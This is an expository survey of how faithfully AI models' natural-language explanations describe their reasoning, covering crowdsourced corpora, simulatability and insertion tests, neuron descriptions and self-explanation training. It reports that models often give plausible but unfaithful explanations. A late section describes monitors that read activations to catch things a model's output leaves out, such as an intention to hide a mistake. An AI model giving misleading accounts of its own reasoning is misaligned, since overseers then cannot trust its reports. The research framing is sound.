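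In two further experiments, networks often gave correct labels with incorrect explanations. A network that read only the hypothesis labelled 66 of the first 100 test pairs correctly by exploiting annotation artifacts, but its explanations scored only 6.83 out of 100. Camburu and colleagues also tested the predict-then-explain network on sentence pairs from MultiNLI, which covers more varied kinds of text. It still labelled 57% correctly. In a sample of 100, however, only 1.92% of the explanations that accompanied correct labels were correct. Most were nonsense or off topic, and they did not describe how the network arrived at those labels.

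### Why similarity to human text is a poor test

BLEU, the word-overlap score in the table, does not reveal these problems. The predict-then-explain network scored 22.40 against the workers' explanations, almost the same as the 22.51 the workers scored against each other, although about two-thirds of the network's explanations were wrong. The other two networks scored higher than the workers. Camburu and colleagues concluded that BLEU was unreliable for this task and relied on hand grading.

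Measures that compare meaning instead of exact words have a similar weakness. In *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023) had people answer questions before and after reading a model's free-text explanation. Only 15% to 18% of the explanations turned a wrong answer into a right one. An explanation's similarity to a human-written one, measured with BERTScore, was almost unrelated to whether it helped, with correlations of about 0.04 and 0.06 on the study's two sets of questions.

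The next generation of models wrote much more convincing explanations. For WT5, Narang and colleagues took T5, a language model already trained on a large amount of web text, and trained it with the usual loss to write a label followed by an explanation when the input began with the word "explain". The largest version labelled 92.3% of e-SNLI's test pairs correctly. Crowd workers approved 90% of its explanations, compared with 78% of e-SNLI's own.

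WT5 also needed few examples. After training on only 100 e-SNLI explanations, it had a higher BLEU score than any earlier model trained on the whole corpus. This suggests that T5 could already justify answers and mostly learned the expected form from the corpus. Narang and colleagues acknowledged that the model might make up a reasonable-sounding explanation.

### Does the explanation help an observer?

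Simulatability is how much an explanation helps an observer predict the target model's output. The obvious measure is the difference in the observer's accuracy with and without the explanation, but an explanation can score well by giving the answer away. For example, "This pair is a contradiction" makes the output easy to predict without giving any reason for it.

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, proposed a correction. Their observer is a copy of T5 trained to predict the target's outputs. It makes three predictions for each item: from the input alone, from the explanation alone, and from both. If it is right from the explanation alone, the explanation counts as leaking. The score is the average of two gains:

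LAS = ½ · (gain for leaking explanations + gain for non-leaking explanations)

Each gain is the observer's accuracy with the input and explanation minus its accuracy with the input alone.

Suppose there are 100 explanations, of which 80 leak.

| | Items | Right from the input alone | Right with the explanation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80 | 56 (70%) | 80 (100%) | +30 points |
| Not leaking | 20 | 14 (70%) | 12 (60%) | −10 points |
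| All | 100 | 70 (70%) | 92 (92%) | +22 points |

The uncorrected gain is 22 points. The corrected score is (30 − 10) / 2, or 10 points, because the 20 explanations that don't leak count for as much as the 80 that do. The observer did worse with those 20, which the uncorrected gain doesn't show.

By this definition, about 97% of the workers' explanations in e-SNLI and about 85% of those in CoS-E leak the answer. The correction stops leaks from dominating the score without counting them as faults.

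Hase and colleagues used it to compare four designs, all built from T5. In the first two, one model learned both to label and to explain. In the other two, a second model chose the label from the input and the explanation.

| Design | e-SNLI: LAS | e-SNLI: BLEU | CoS-E: LAS | CoS-E: BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, explaining without seeing its label | −15.8 | 19.5 | −7.1 | 6.3 |
| One model, explaining the label it chose | 4.3 | 19.4 | −1.3 | 5.4 |
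| Explanation first, then label | 0.6 | 20.0 | 3.8 | 7.1 |
| An explanation for every possible label, then a choice | 6.7 | 20.9 | 10.3 | 7.1 |
| Human explanations | 4.3 | – | 14.7 | – |

On e-SNLI, the BLEU scores differ by only 1.5 points, while the corrected scores range from −15.8 to 6.7. The worst design's sentences resembled the workers' about as closely as the other designs' did, but they misled the observer. The differences near the top are less certain because the two best corrected scores have margins of error of more than four points.

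Three of the researchers also took the observer's role on 600 items. Their judgements of which explanations leaked the answer matched the model's fairly well (a rank correlation of 0.53), but their scores for individual explanations matched less closely (0.29). Ratings from Mechanical Turk workers did not follow the corrected score at all. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation leaked the answer, so a team that filters its corpus by worker approval may be selecting for leaks.

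The corrected test still has a larger problem, because the observer predicts the target's output on the same input that the explanation is about. The two film-review classifiers, one using sentiment words and the other the star rating, give the same label to every review in the collection. The explanation "the writer praises the cast" therefore helps an observer equally with both, though it is false of the rating classifier. A test has to change the input to tell the two apart.

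### Changing the input

In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) inserted words into an input until the model's answer changed, then checked whether its new explanation mentioned any of them. In one e-SNLI pair, the premise describes a musician in a black suit and the hypothesis is "A tall person in a suit". The model answered neutral and explained that not all men are tall. Inserting "blue" before "suit" changed the answer to contradiction, but the new explanation, "A man is not a tall person", did not mention the colour.

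They applied the test to the same four designs. For 61% to 67% of the e-SNLI test items, depending on the design, they found an insertion that changed the answer. In about half of those cases, the explanation didn't mention the insertion. For CoS-E, more than four-fifths of the explanations didn't mention it. No design was consistently the most faithful, so the test doesn't clearly favor either explaining first or predicting first.

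These figures are not overall rates of unfaithfulness, because trying more insertions would probably uncover more failures, and an inserted word can change the answer indirectly by making the model rely on something else in the sentence. Passing the test is also weak evidence of faithfulness, since an explanation that copied the whole input would always pass. The test would still catch an unfaithful explanation of the rating classifier. Inserting a low score into a favourable review would switch the classifier's answer to negative, and an explanation that complained only about the plot would fail.

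Atanasova and colleagues also tested explanations by turning them back into inputs. One model labelled a pair neutral because "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat". When given "People are talking" as the premise and "They are having a chat" as the hypothesis, it predicted entailment, contradicting its explanation. This happened in 8% to 10% of e-SNLI's test items, but they could build such inputs for fewer than half of the items, because the explanation had to follow a known formula and contain two complete sentences.

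### Looking for contradictions

A model may also contradict itself from one explanation to the next. For their work on inconsistent explanations, Camburu and colleagues searched for such cases in the explain-then-predict network with attention. They trained a reverse network to write a hypothesis from a premise and an explanation. The search then had four steps:

1. Take an explanation that the original network gave for a test item.
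2. Create a contradictory version by deleting "not" or by replacing one label's formula with another's.
3. Ask the reverse network for a hypothesis that might lead to the contradictory version.
4. Give the original network that hypothesis with the same premise, and check whether it writes the contradictory sentence word for word.

For a premise about a man snowboarding in midair, the network predicted that the man was outside in the snow, with the explanation "Snowboarding is done outside". For the same premise and the hypothesis "The guy is outside", it predicted contradiction, with the explanation "Snowboarding is not done outside".

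Starting from 9,824 test items, the search found 1,044 contradictory pairs, or 540 without duplicates. In a sample of 100, 82% of the new hypotheses were realistic, which leaves about 443 distinct pairs, or 4.5% of the test items. This rate is low, but the search missed any contradiction with slightly different wording. Camburu and colleagues had found none when they searched by hand.

A contradiction between explanations shows that something is wrong, but not whether at least one explanation misreports the model's reasoning or the model really used contradictory reasons. Suppose a model answers two questions about the same picture. Its explanation for the first answer is that the picture contains a dog, but its explanation for the second, about a husky, is that there is no dog. Both explanations could be faithful if the model detected the dog only the first time.

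Consistency doesn't prove faithfulness either. An explanation model that credited the cast for every positive review would never contradict itself, but it would be wrong about the rating classifier every time. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) describes the difficulty behind all these tests: researchers usually don't know the real reasoning process, so they judge an explanation by how the output responds to changes in the input.

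### What human highlights do to a model

Training a model on human highlights might change how it works to match what people describe, rather than teach it to describe how it already works.

In *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?*, Strout, Zhang and Mooney (2019) compared two networks that classified film reviews by giving each sentence a weight. One learned the weights from sentences that people had highlighted, and the other learned them without the highlights. Each network's explanation was its three most heavily weighted sentences. Mechanical Turk workers compared the two explanations for 166 reviews that both networks had classified correctly. They preferred the explanation from the network trained on highlights for 43% of the reviews and the other network's for 20%, and judged the rest equal.

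This is a gain in plausibility, because the workers judged how well the sentences supported the label and nobody tested whether removing them would change the output. In the few reviews that both networks got wrong, the one trained on highlights tended to pick sentences that supported its mistake, while the other more often picked evidence for the correct label. A reader would therefore have been less likely to notice the first network's error.

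Resck, Raimundo and Poco (2024) measured both properties in *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers*. They added a second loss that trains a classifier to recognise the right label from the words people highlighted alone and to respond less to random words from the same text. They then used a separate method, LIME, to explain the classifier by deleting words and observing the effect. LIME's explanations moved closer to the human highlights in all nine combinations of model and dataset, though usually by less than three percentage points.

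The results for faithfulness were mixed. Sufficiency rose in seven of the nine combinations and stayed the same in two, while comprehensiveness fell slightly in six. The rise in sufficiency is partly to be expected, because the extra training rewards the model for answering from highlighted words alone. The fall in comprehensiveness suggests that the model could still answer from the rest of the text.

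Accuracy usually fell by less than one point, but one simple classifier of hateful posts lost more than nine. Critics object that pursuing plausibility can produce explanations that persuade people without being true. Resck and colleagues reply that they never trained LIME to be plausible and changed only the classifier's own decisions. That is a good defence if the classifier comes to rely on the highlighted words, so a team that uses this method should report both measures of faithfulness. The results from Resck and colleagues support at most a modest gain.

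### Models that explain themselves on request

Today's language models explain their answers on request, without a dedicated corpus of crowdsourced explanations. Many of the old questions and some of the old tests still apply to them. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025), for example, used the insertion test with 20 insertions per item to evaluate explanations that models had revised themselves.

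Mayne, Kang and colleagues (*A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, 2026) argue that newer models need a more natural test, because random insertions can produce odd inputs and stronger models are harder to fool with planted hints. They took real records, such as descriptions of heart patients, and paired each with another that differed in one or two features. An observer sees a model's answer for the first patient and predicts its answer for the second, once without the model's explanation and once with it. If the patients differ only in age and the model's answer changes, a faithful explanation should have mentioned age.

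Their score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise the observer's accuracy from 70% to 79%, they gain 9 of a possible 30 points, for a score of 30%. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases. Five language models, some of them among the 18, acted as observers. Every model's explanations raised observers' accuracy, with scores between 11% and 37%. The average score across models was 43% for predicting diabetes but only 6% for moral dilemmas.

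Between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

Mayne and colleagues then replaced each explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. The replacements scored 28% to 33%, compared with 30% to 36% for the models' own explanations. The models' own explanations scored higher in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack.

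The outsiders' score matters just as much for explanation corpora. Like a crowd worker, the outside model knew nothing about how the target worked, yet its explanation gave observers about nine-tenths of the benefit. An outsider's reasons can be a good guide to a model that weighs the evidence similarly, but they can't supply the remaining tenth, which is specific to the target.

Models can also identify important words about as well as people can. In the 2026 version of *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, Brandl and Eberle asked four open-weight language models to highlight the evidence for their correct answers. Agreement with human highlights was mostly moderate on short English film reviews but slight to fair on claims about climate change. When they hid the highlighted words in film reviews and news articles, the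 models' choices affected the output at least as much as the human ones. This advantage was clearest when a program first sorted the words by their effect, and hiding them in random order had a weaker effect. The models had therefore found useful words but had not shown which mattered most.

Hong and Roth (2026) also compared explaining before and after answering in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* A model either reasoned step by step before it answered, which resembles explaining first, or justified its answer afterwards. They used yes-or-no questions and altered versions of them, and both kinds of explanation helped people and language models predict the model's answers to the altered questions. When a weaker language model made the predictions, step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by an average of 30.2 points and explanations written afterwards by 31.5. For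 a stronger one, the gains were 14.9 and 15.6 points. Reasoning first gave no advantage, and the gains depended heavily on how Hong and Roth had altered the questions.

*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how text can help produce an answer without explaining it. In its example, a program calculates the sequence 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42 one number at a time, using the earlier numbers to find the next. The program needs the written numbers, but they don't reveal the formula. It would work just as well if it added 10 to every number it wrote and subtracted 10 from every number it read, but anyone who took the written numbers at face value would then misunderstand them. The example shows that written reasoning can mislead in this way, but not how often it does, so each model still needs testing.

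The tests by Mayne and colleagues are also limited, because they cover choices between two answers, report averages, and gave the models no obvious reason to hide anything. Mayne and colleagues suggest using their score as a training reward, so that a model would learn from how well its explanations predict its own behaviour instead of how closely they match a person's. Hase and colleagues tried something similar in 2020, rewarding explanations that helped the observer and penalising leaks. In their more stable version, the share of leaking explanations fell from 86% to 75% for one CoS-E model, but only one of four changes in the corrected score was statistically significant.

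## Explanations based on the target model's own activity

Mayne and colleagues propose a reward that would take the training signal from the target model instead of from people. Crowd workers can also provide information about a target if they see evidence of what happens inside it, as they did in thousands of past Mechanical Turk tasks.

### Describing what a neuron responds to

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022) introduced MILAN, a program that describes individual neurons in networks that process images. Each neuron computes a number for each region of an image, and a high number means a strong response to that region. In a network trained to recognise scenes, for example, one neuron responded to grass near animals but not to other grass.

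MILAN learned from descriptions written by people. For each neuron, a program ran a large set of images through the network, kept the 15 that activated the neuron most and highlighted the regions where its response was in the top 1%. Workers had to summarise in one sentence everything inside the highlighted regions, which might show the same thing or several different things. The instructions did not mention neurons. Workers spent about 30 seconds on each description and earned eight cents for it, or $9.60 an hour.

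The resulting corpus covers about 20,000 neurons from seven networks. Four of the networks classify objects or scenes, two generate images, and one learned from images without labels. Three workers described each neuron, and wages totaled about $4,900. Workers needed an approval rate of at least 95% and at least 100 approved HITs. The second requirement kept out newcomers whose rate counted as 100% by default. Workers also had to pass a short test in which they chose the best description for each of two neurons from another network.

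These workers had no more model expertise than the people who wrote e-SNLI. They did not need it, because the program had already recorded the neuron's activity and picked out the evidence. They only had to look at 15 pictures and say what the marked parts showed, which required no special knowledge. Describing a neuron in a network trained on lung scans would be harder, because workers would need task expertise to name what they saw.

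The highlighted regions also depended on the target, so the workers' text carries information about it, which explanations of correct labels do not.

### How MILAN chooses its words

MILAN uses two models trained on the workers' text. One estimates p(d | E), the probability that a person would give the description d to the set of highlighted images E. The other estimates p(d), the probability that a person would use that description for any neuron at all. MILAN generates 50 likely descriptions and picks the one with the highest value of

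log p(d | E) − λ log p(d)

where λ is 0.2. Subtracting the second term favours descriptions that people seldom use, which tend to be more specific. Suppose "animals" has a probability of 2% for these images and 1% for any neuron, while "dog noses" has 1.5% and 0.01%. "Animals" is the likelier description, but it scores −2.99 and "dog noses" scores −2.36, so MILAN chooses "dog noses". A larger λ would favour specific descriptions more strongly, but it would also penalise common words such as "the" and make the text clumsy.

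Hernandez and colleagues left one network at a time out of MILAN's training data, then tested MILAN on that network. They used BERTScore to compare its descriptions with the workers'. The table also shows the scores for NetDissect, an older method that picks a label from a fixed list, and the average agreement between workers.

| Network left out | NetDissect | MILAN without the second term | MILAN | Workers with each other |
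|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, trained on objects | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| AlexNet, trained on scenes | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| ResNet, trained on objects | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| ResNet, trained on scenes | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.17 |

MILAN's descriptions matched the workers' descriptions more closely than the workers' descriptions matched each other, but this doesn't mean MILAN describes neurons better than people do. Its descriptions were shorter (2.7 words on average, compared with 4.5) and used about 1,000 different words, compared with 4,600, and a short, common phrase is more likely to resemble what somebody wrote. The scores may also be calculated differently. If MILAN's score counts only the closest of the three human descriptions, that alone would raise it.

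Agreement between workers is low partly because they interpret the same pictures differently and partly because they word similar interpretations differently. For one neuron, the three descriptions were "chains, poles and animals", "long, thin objects" and "brown snakes". All three could be fair summaries of the same pictures, but only "long, thin objects" suggests that the neuron would respond to a pencil. Settling this disagreement requires a test on the neuron itself. For another neuron, workers wrote "objects that are in pairs" and "two of the same object next to each other", which mean nearly the same thing, so the difference is harmless.

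MILAN made some clear mistakes. It described a neuron as responding to "noodle dishes" when the worker had listed yellow and green animals, food, instruments and other objects. It gave the vague description "similar color patterns" when a worker had written "sea life". In a third case, the highlighted regions showed a crowd, but MILAN described the athletes beside it.

Even so, the descriptions were accurate enough to help repair a network. Hernandez and colleagues trained an image classifier on pictures of ten kinds of object. Half of the pictures had the correct name written in the corner. The classifier's accuracy was 58.8% on test pictures with a randomly chosen name in the corner, compared with 69.9% on pictures without misleading text. MILAN's descriptions mentioned text, words or letters for 300 of the 1,024 neurons the researchers examined. Deleting 13 of these 300 raised accuracy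 on the misleading pictures by 4.9 percentage points, whereas choosing from all the neurons in the same way gained less than one point. The researchers used the misleading pictures to decide when to stop deleting neurons, but accuracy still rose by 3.1 points when they did not.

This is better evidence of faithfulness than agreement with workers, because it depends on what the neurons do. However, it supports the descriptions of text neurons as a group, not every description MILAN writes.

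### What the strongest images leave out

A neuron that responds most strongly to dog noses may also respond, slightly less strongly, to buttons and wheels. If all 15 images shown to workers are of dog noses, neither the workers' descriptions nor MILAN's will mention the buttons and wheels. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) object in *CoSy* that the strongest images represent only one extreme of a neuron's behaviour. A description can therefore score well against what people wrote about those images and still miss other things the neuron responds to.

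Workers also saw no pictures that failed to activate the neuron. Fifteen pictures of grass near animals can't show whether the neuron would respond to an empty field. Adding some pictures with weak responses to the form would let workers rule out "grass". The pictures also don't show how the rest of the network uses the neuron's output, so a description of what activates a neuron does not explain any particular decision.

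Kopf and colleagues test a description of a neuron against the neuron's own responses. They use an image generator to make pictures of whatever the description mentions, then compare the neuron's responses to these pictures with its responses to a varied set of ordinary photographs. The score is the AUROC, here the chance that the neuron responds more strongly to a generated picture than to an ordinary one. They checked the method on output neurons, whose meaning is known because each stands for one class. Average scores were 0.98 or 0.99 for correct labels and 0.44 to 0.49 for random labels.

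They then tested 50 neurons near the end of each of six networks. MILAN's average scores ranged from 0.44 to 0.65, not much better than random labels. CLIP-Dissect, which selects the word whose presence across many images best matches the neuron's activity, scored 0.78 to 0.95. INVERT, which selects the label whose images the neuron best separates from all others, scored 0.73 to 0.96.

The gap is too large to dismiss, but the test may account for part of it. INVERT chooses its labels by maximising the kind of score the test uses. MILAN often wrote abstract descriptions, such as "white areas" or "similar patterns", which are hard for an image generator to draw. The test scored MILAN's descriptions but not the workers', so it can't separate the faults of the corpus from those of the model trained on it.

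Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, blame the model's training. They argue that imitating a fairly small set of human descriptions makes MILAN unreliable on networks unlike those in the corpus. Their alternative, Describe-and-Dissect, needs no human descriptions of neurons:

1. An existing program writes a caption for each image, or part of an image, that strongly activates the neuron.
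2. A language model summarises what the captions have in common and proposes five descriptions.
3. An image generator draws ten pictures for each description.
4. The target network processes the new pictures, and a score based largely on the neuron's responses decides which description to keep.

In a study on Mechanical Turk, workers chose these descriptions as the best more than twice as often as those from the best earlier method. People had moved from writing the descriptions to judging them, as they had with GPT-3's explanations. But the method uses the neuron's response to choose a description, so it does not depend on the workers' approval.

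### Training on measurements

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, used the results of tests on a target model to train explanation models. Both the target and the explanation model are language models. Training lowers

L = −E_q [log p(T(M, q) | q)]

where q is a question about the target M, T(M, q) is the answer that the tests give, p is the probability that the explanation model assigns to that answer, and E_q means the average over all questions. This is the same kind of loss as the one for e-SNLI's explanations, except that a test result replaces the worker's sentence. The target now appears in the formula, so a different target leads to different training text. For the two imaginary film-review classifiers, a program could record whether deleting "7/10" from a review changed the label.

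Li and colleagues trained models to answer three kinds of question.

| Question | Where the training answer comes from | Example of an answer |
|---|---|---|
| What does this internal feature respond to? | A library of descriptions based on the feature's activity | City names |
| What happens if an internal activation changes? | Copying in an activation from another sentence and reading the new output | The output changes to Italy |
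| What happens without part of the input? | Deleting that part and running the target again | The answer changes to C |

A feature is a pattern in the target's activations that tends to appear in response to one kind of content. Researchers find features with a program called a sparse autoencoder. Li and colleagues inserted the numbers that represent a feature into the explanation model's input as if they were a word, and trained the model to complete a sentence about what the feature meant.

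They scored the results in two ways. First, GPT-4.1-mini compared each new description with the one in the library. For the second score, a language model used the description to predict how strongly the feature would respond to each word of a text, and the researchers calculated the correlation between the predicted and real responses. The table gives both scores for features of the model Llama-3.1-8B, with 100 as the maximum. The last column gives the second score for complete activations, which the explanation models had not learned to describe.

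| Explanation method | Match with the library | Predicting the feature | Predicting complete activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, trained | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, trained | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 |
| Description of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 33.7 | 38.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained, best of five attempts | 40.1 | 36.4 | 43.3 |

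The model trained to explain its own features beat Qwen, a model from another developer, and did much better than copying the description of the most similar feature. It also needed little data, reaching 71% of its final score for matching the library with 1,024 training features per layer (0.8% of the total). With the same amount of data, Qwen reached 35% of its final score.

Li and colleagues attribute such results to privileged access, a model's ability to explain its own internal workings more accurately than other models can. The table suggests that similarity to the target is what matters. Llama-3-8B, an earlier version with almost identical activations, did just as well. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored only 63.9 for matching the library until the researchers gave it a head start in translating the smaller model's activations into its own, which raised the score to 74.1. A different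 model may therefore score lower because it has to learn to interpret unfamiliar activations. With Gemma-2-9B as the target, the best explanation model was a version of Gemma further trained to follow instructions, which scored 57.1, compared with 43.5 for Gemma-2-9B itself.

### When the correct answers are approximations

A language model wrote the library's descriptions from texts that strongly activated each feature, much as crowd workers wrote MILAN's from images, so they can have the same gaps. The explanation model learned to predict these descriptions, so its explanations are faithful to the target model only when the descriptions are right.

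Li and colleagues examined 100 cases in which the trained explanation model scored zero for matching the library. Poor library descriptions accounted for 43.5% of them. One feature, for example, responded to phrases such as "rather than". The library described it as technical terms related to computation, but the explanation model correctly described it as phrases that indicate comparisons or contrasts. Features that activate too rarely to describe well accounted for another 18% of the cases, and mistakes by the judging model for 11%. Only about 27% were plain errors by the explanation model.

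On average, the trained model's descriptions predicted the features' responses slightly better than the library's did (45.1 against 43.3). A model can evidently learn something more accurate than its training text when the errors in that text follow no pattern. But if the library makes a systematic error, such as usually describing only a feature's strongest responses, the explanation model will learn to do the same.

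The other two kinds of question avoid this weakness, because running the target again gives a definite answer. In one, researchers give the target the prompt "Paris is the capital of" but replace some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of". The explanation model must predict whether the target's output will change, and to what. In the other, the target answers a multiple-choice question with a hint, such as "The answer is B", and the explanation model must predict which answer the target would give without the hint.

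| Explanation model, with Qwen3-8B as the target | Fully correct: changed activations | Fully correct: hint removed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Before training, Qwen predicted that removing the hint would change its answer in only 8.6% of cases, although the researchers had chosen questions for which this happened about half the time. Asking a model to explain itself therefore could not replace training it on its actual behavior.

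A correct prediction does not prove that the explanation model read the target's internal state. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen without the replacement activation, it still got 59.9% of the answers right, so most of the information it needed was in the text of the question. Llama got only 54.1% with the activation, which suggests that Qwen's advantage comes partly from behaving similarly to the target. The source of the knowledge hardly matters if the goal is only to predict what the target will do, but it matters a great deal if the goal is to discover something that the target's text does not reveal.

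### Explaining a model that keeps changing

Training a model to explain itself can also change how it behaves, so if the answers it is trained on describe the original model, they may be out of date by the end of training.

*Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) found that a model can learn to explain its current behaviour even when its training explanations describe how it behaved before training. The researchers recorded how Qwen3-8B answered questions with and without a hint, then trained it to say what would happen if the hint were removed. They added a loss term that penalised the model for drifting from its original answers, but some drift still occurred. On held-out questions, 88% of the trained model's explanations correctly described its new behaviour, but only 78.5% fit its original behaviour.

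When the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the trained model gave the one that fit the new behaviour 79% of the time. The figure was 82% in a second test, where the model judged people's conduct in stories told in the first or third person, and 63% in a third, about whether the user's stated role affected the model's refusals. Guo and colleagues also trained a fresh copy of Qwen to explain the changed model. This copy was right only 78.5% of the time, so the new behaviour was not simply easier to predict.

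The effect disappeared when they removed the penalty for drifting. They suggest that the training text must stay mostly true of the model as it changes. To test this, they continually rewrote the answers so that a chosen share matched the model's current behaviour and the rest were wrong. The effect appeared when at least 70% matched. At 60% or below, the explanations became poor descriptions of both the old and new behaviour.

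Another experiment is hard to reconcile with that threshold. Guo and colleagues replaced all of Qwen's training answers with answers describing Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The two models agreed on only 53% of the questions, yet the trained Qwen still described itself correctly 69% of the time, and its explanations fitted its own behaviour better than they fitted Llama's or the original Qwen's. Training on another model's consistent behaviour may do less harm than training on random errors. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their account of when the effect occurs is incomplete, and one of their experiments with different training speeds counts against it.

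They also looked for a connection inside the model by copying activations from one question to another. This changed both the model's answer and its explanation, and the sizes of the two changes correlated at 0.89 across parts of the network, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty. The explanation therefore seems to draw on some of the same computation as the answer, at least when the penalty is in place.

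This may explain how the model could describe behaviour it had learned outside its explanation training. In one test, it learned answers to nonsense questions, but its explanation training covered only ordinary questions. It still correctly explained its behaviour on 90.5% of the nonsense questions.

The experiment with Llama's answers is directly relevant to crowdsourced text because it shows that explanations written without knowledge of a model can sometimes teach that model to report on itself. But each answer in the training text predicted what would happen after a specific change, and many of those predictions were also true of Qwen. A crowd worker who gives a reason for a correct label makes no such prediction. Guo and colleagues did not test whether free-text reasons could have the same effect, and they trained and tested each model on a single task.

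### Why developers want to read internal activity

Language models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes their text less useful for monitoring. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. He also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

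Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a complete account of how a network works. According to Lindsey, it now focuses more on research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its aims include improving monitors that inspect a model's activations directly and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, which often means working out what influenced the model when it acted.

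A monitor has to report what the model's output leaves out, such as an intention to hide a mistake. Training the monitor on people's reasons for correct answers would teach it to give a respectable reason whether or not the model had one. Training it on measurements of the model's own activity avoids this problem, but Li and colleagues warn that users may come to trust a model's accounts of itself too much, and advise checking them with direct tests when the stakes are high.

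### Human descriptions and measurements compared

| | Workers explain correct labels | Workers describe internal activity | Measurements on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Wages for every item | Wages, plus computing to select the evidence | Computing, with no wages for each item |
| Readability | Sentences that give a reason | Short phrases | Short phrases or a fixed form of words |
| Coverage | Any input that people understand | Parts of a model whose strongest inputs people can recognise | Whatever changes or features researchers decide to test |
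| Faithfulness | Only by coincidence | Partial, because workers see only the strongest responses | High for the change tested; for features, limited by the quality of the descriptions |

Measurements are usually cheaper than crowdsourced explanations once the software exists. Guo and colleagues produced each training answer about a hint by running the model twice, and they did this for all 14,042 questions in their collection. Paying workers even eight cents to describe each result would have cost over $1,100, and the workers could have added nothing to the model's output.

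The measured answers are much less informative to read. A user who reads "The most likely output would change to C" learns that the hint mattered, but not whether the model used it as evidence or just copied the letter. Further tests could distinguish the two, for instance by saying that the hint came from an unreliable source. But someone has to think of each test, whereas a person who writes freely can mention a factor that nobody had planned to measure.

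Measurements also need variety in the target's behaviour. Guo and colleagues point out that if a model refuses nearly every harmful request, removing any part of the input barely changes its answer. An explanation model trained on such data would learn to say "no change" every time, which would usually be right, without learning why the target refuses.

People are still useful for checking the training text. Someone found the fault in the "rather than" description by reading the texts that activated the feature and comparing them with both descriptions. Like the MILAN workers' task, this required no knowledge of how the network was built. A team could pay annotators to make the same comparison for a random sample of features, including some texts that don't activate the feature, and use the results to correct the library before training on it.
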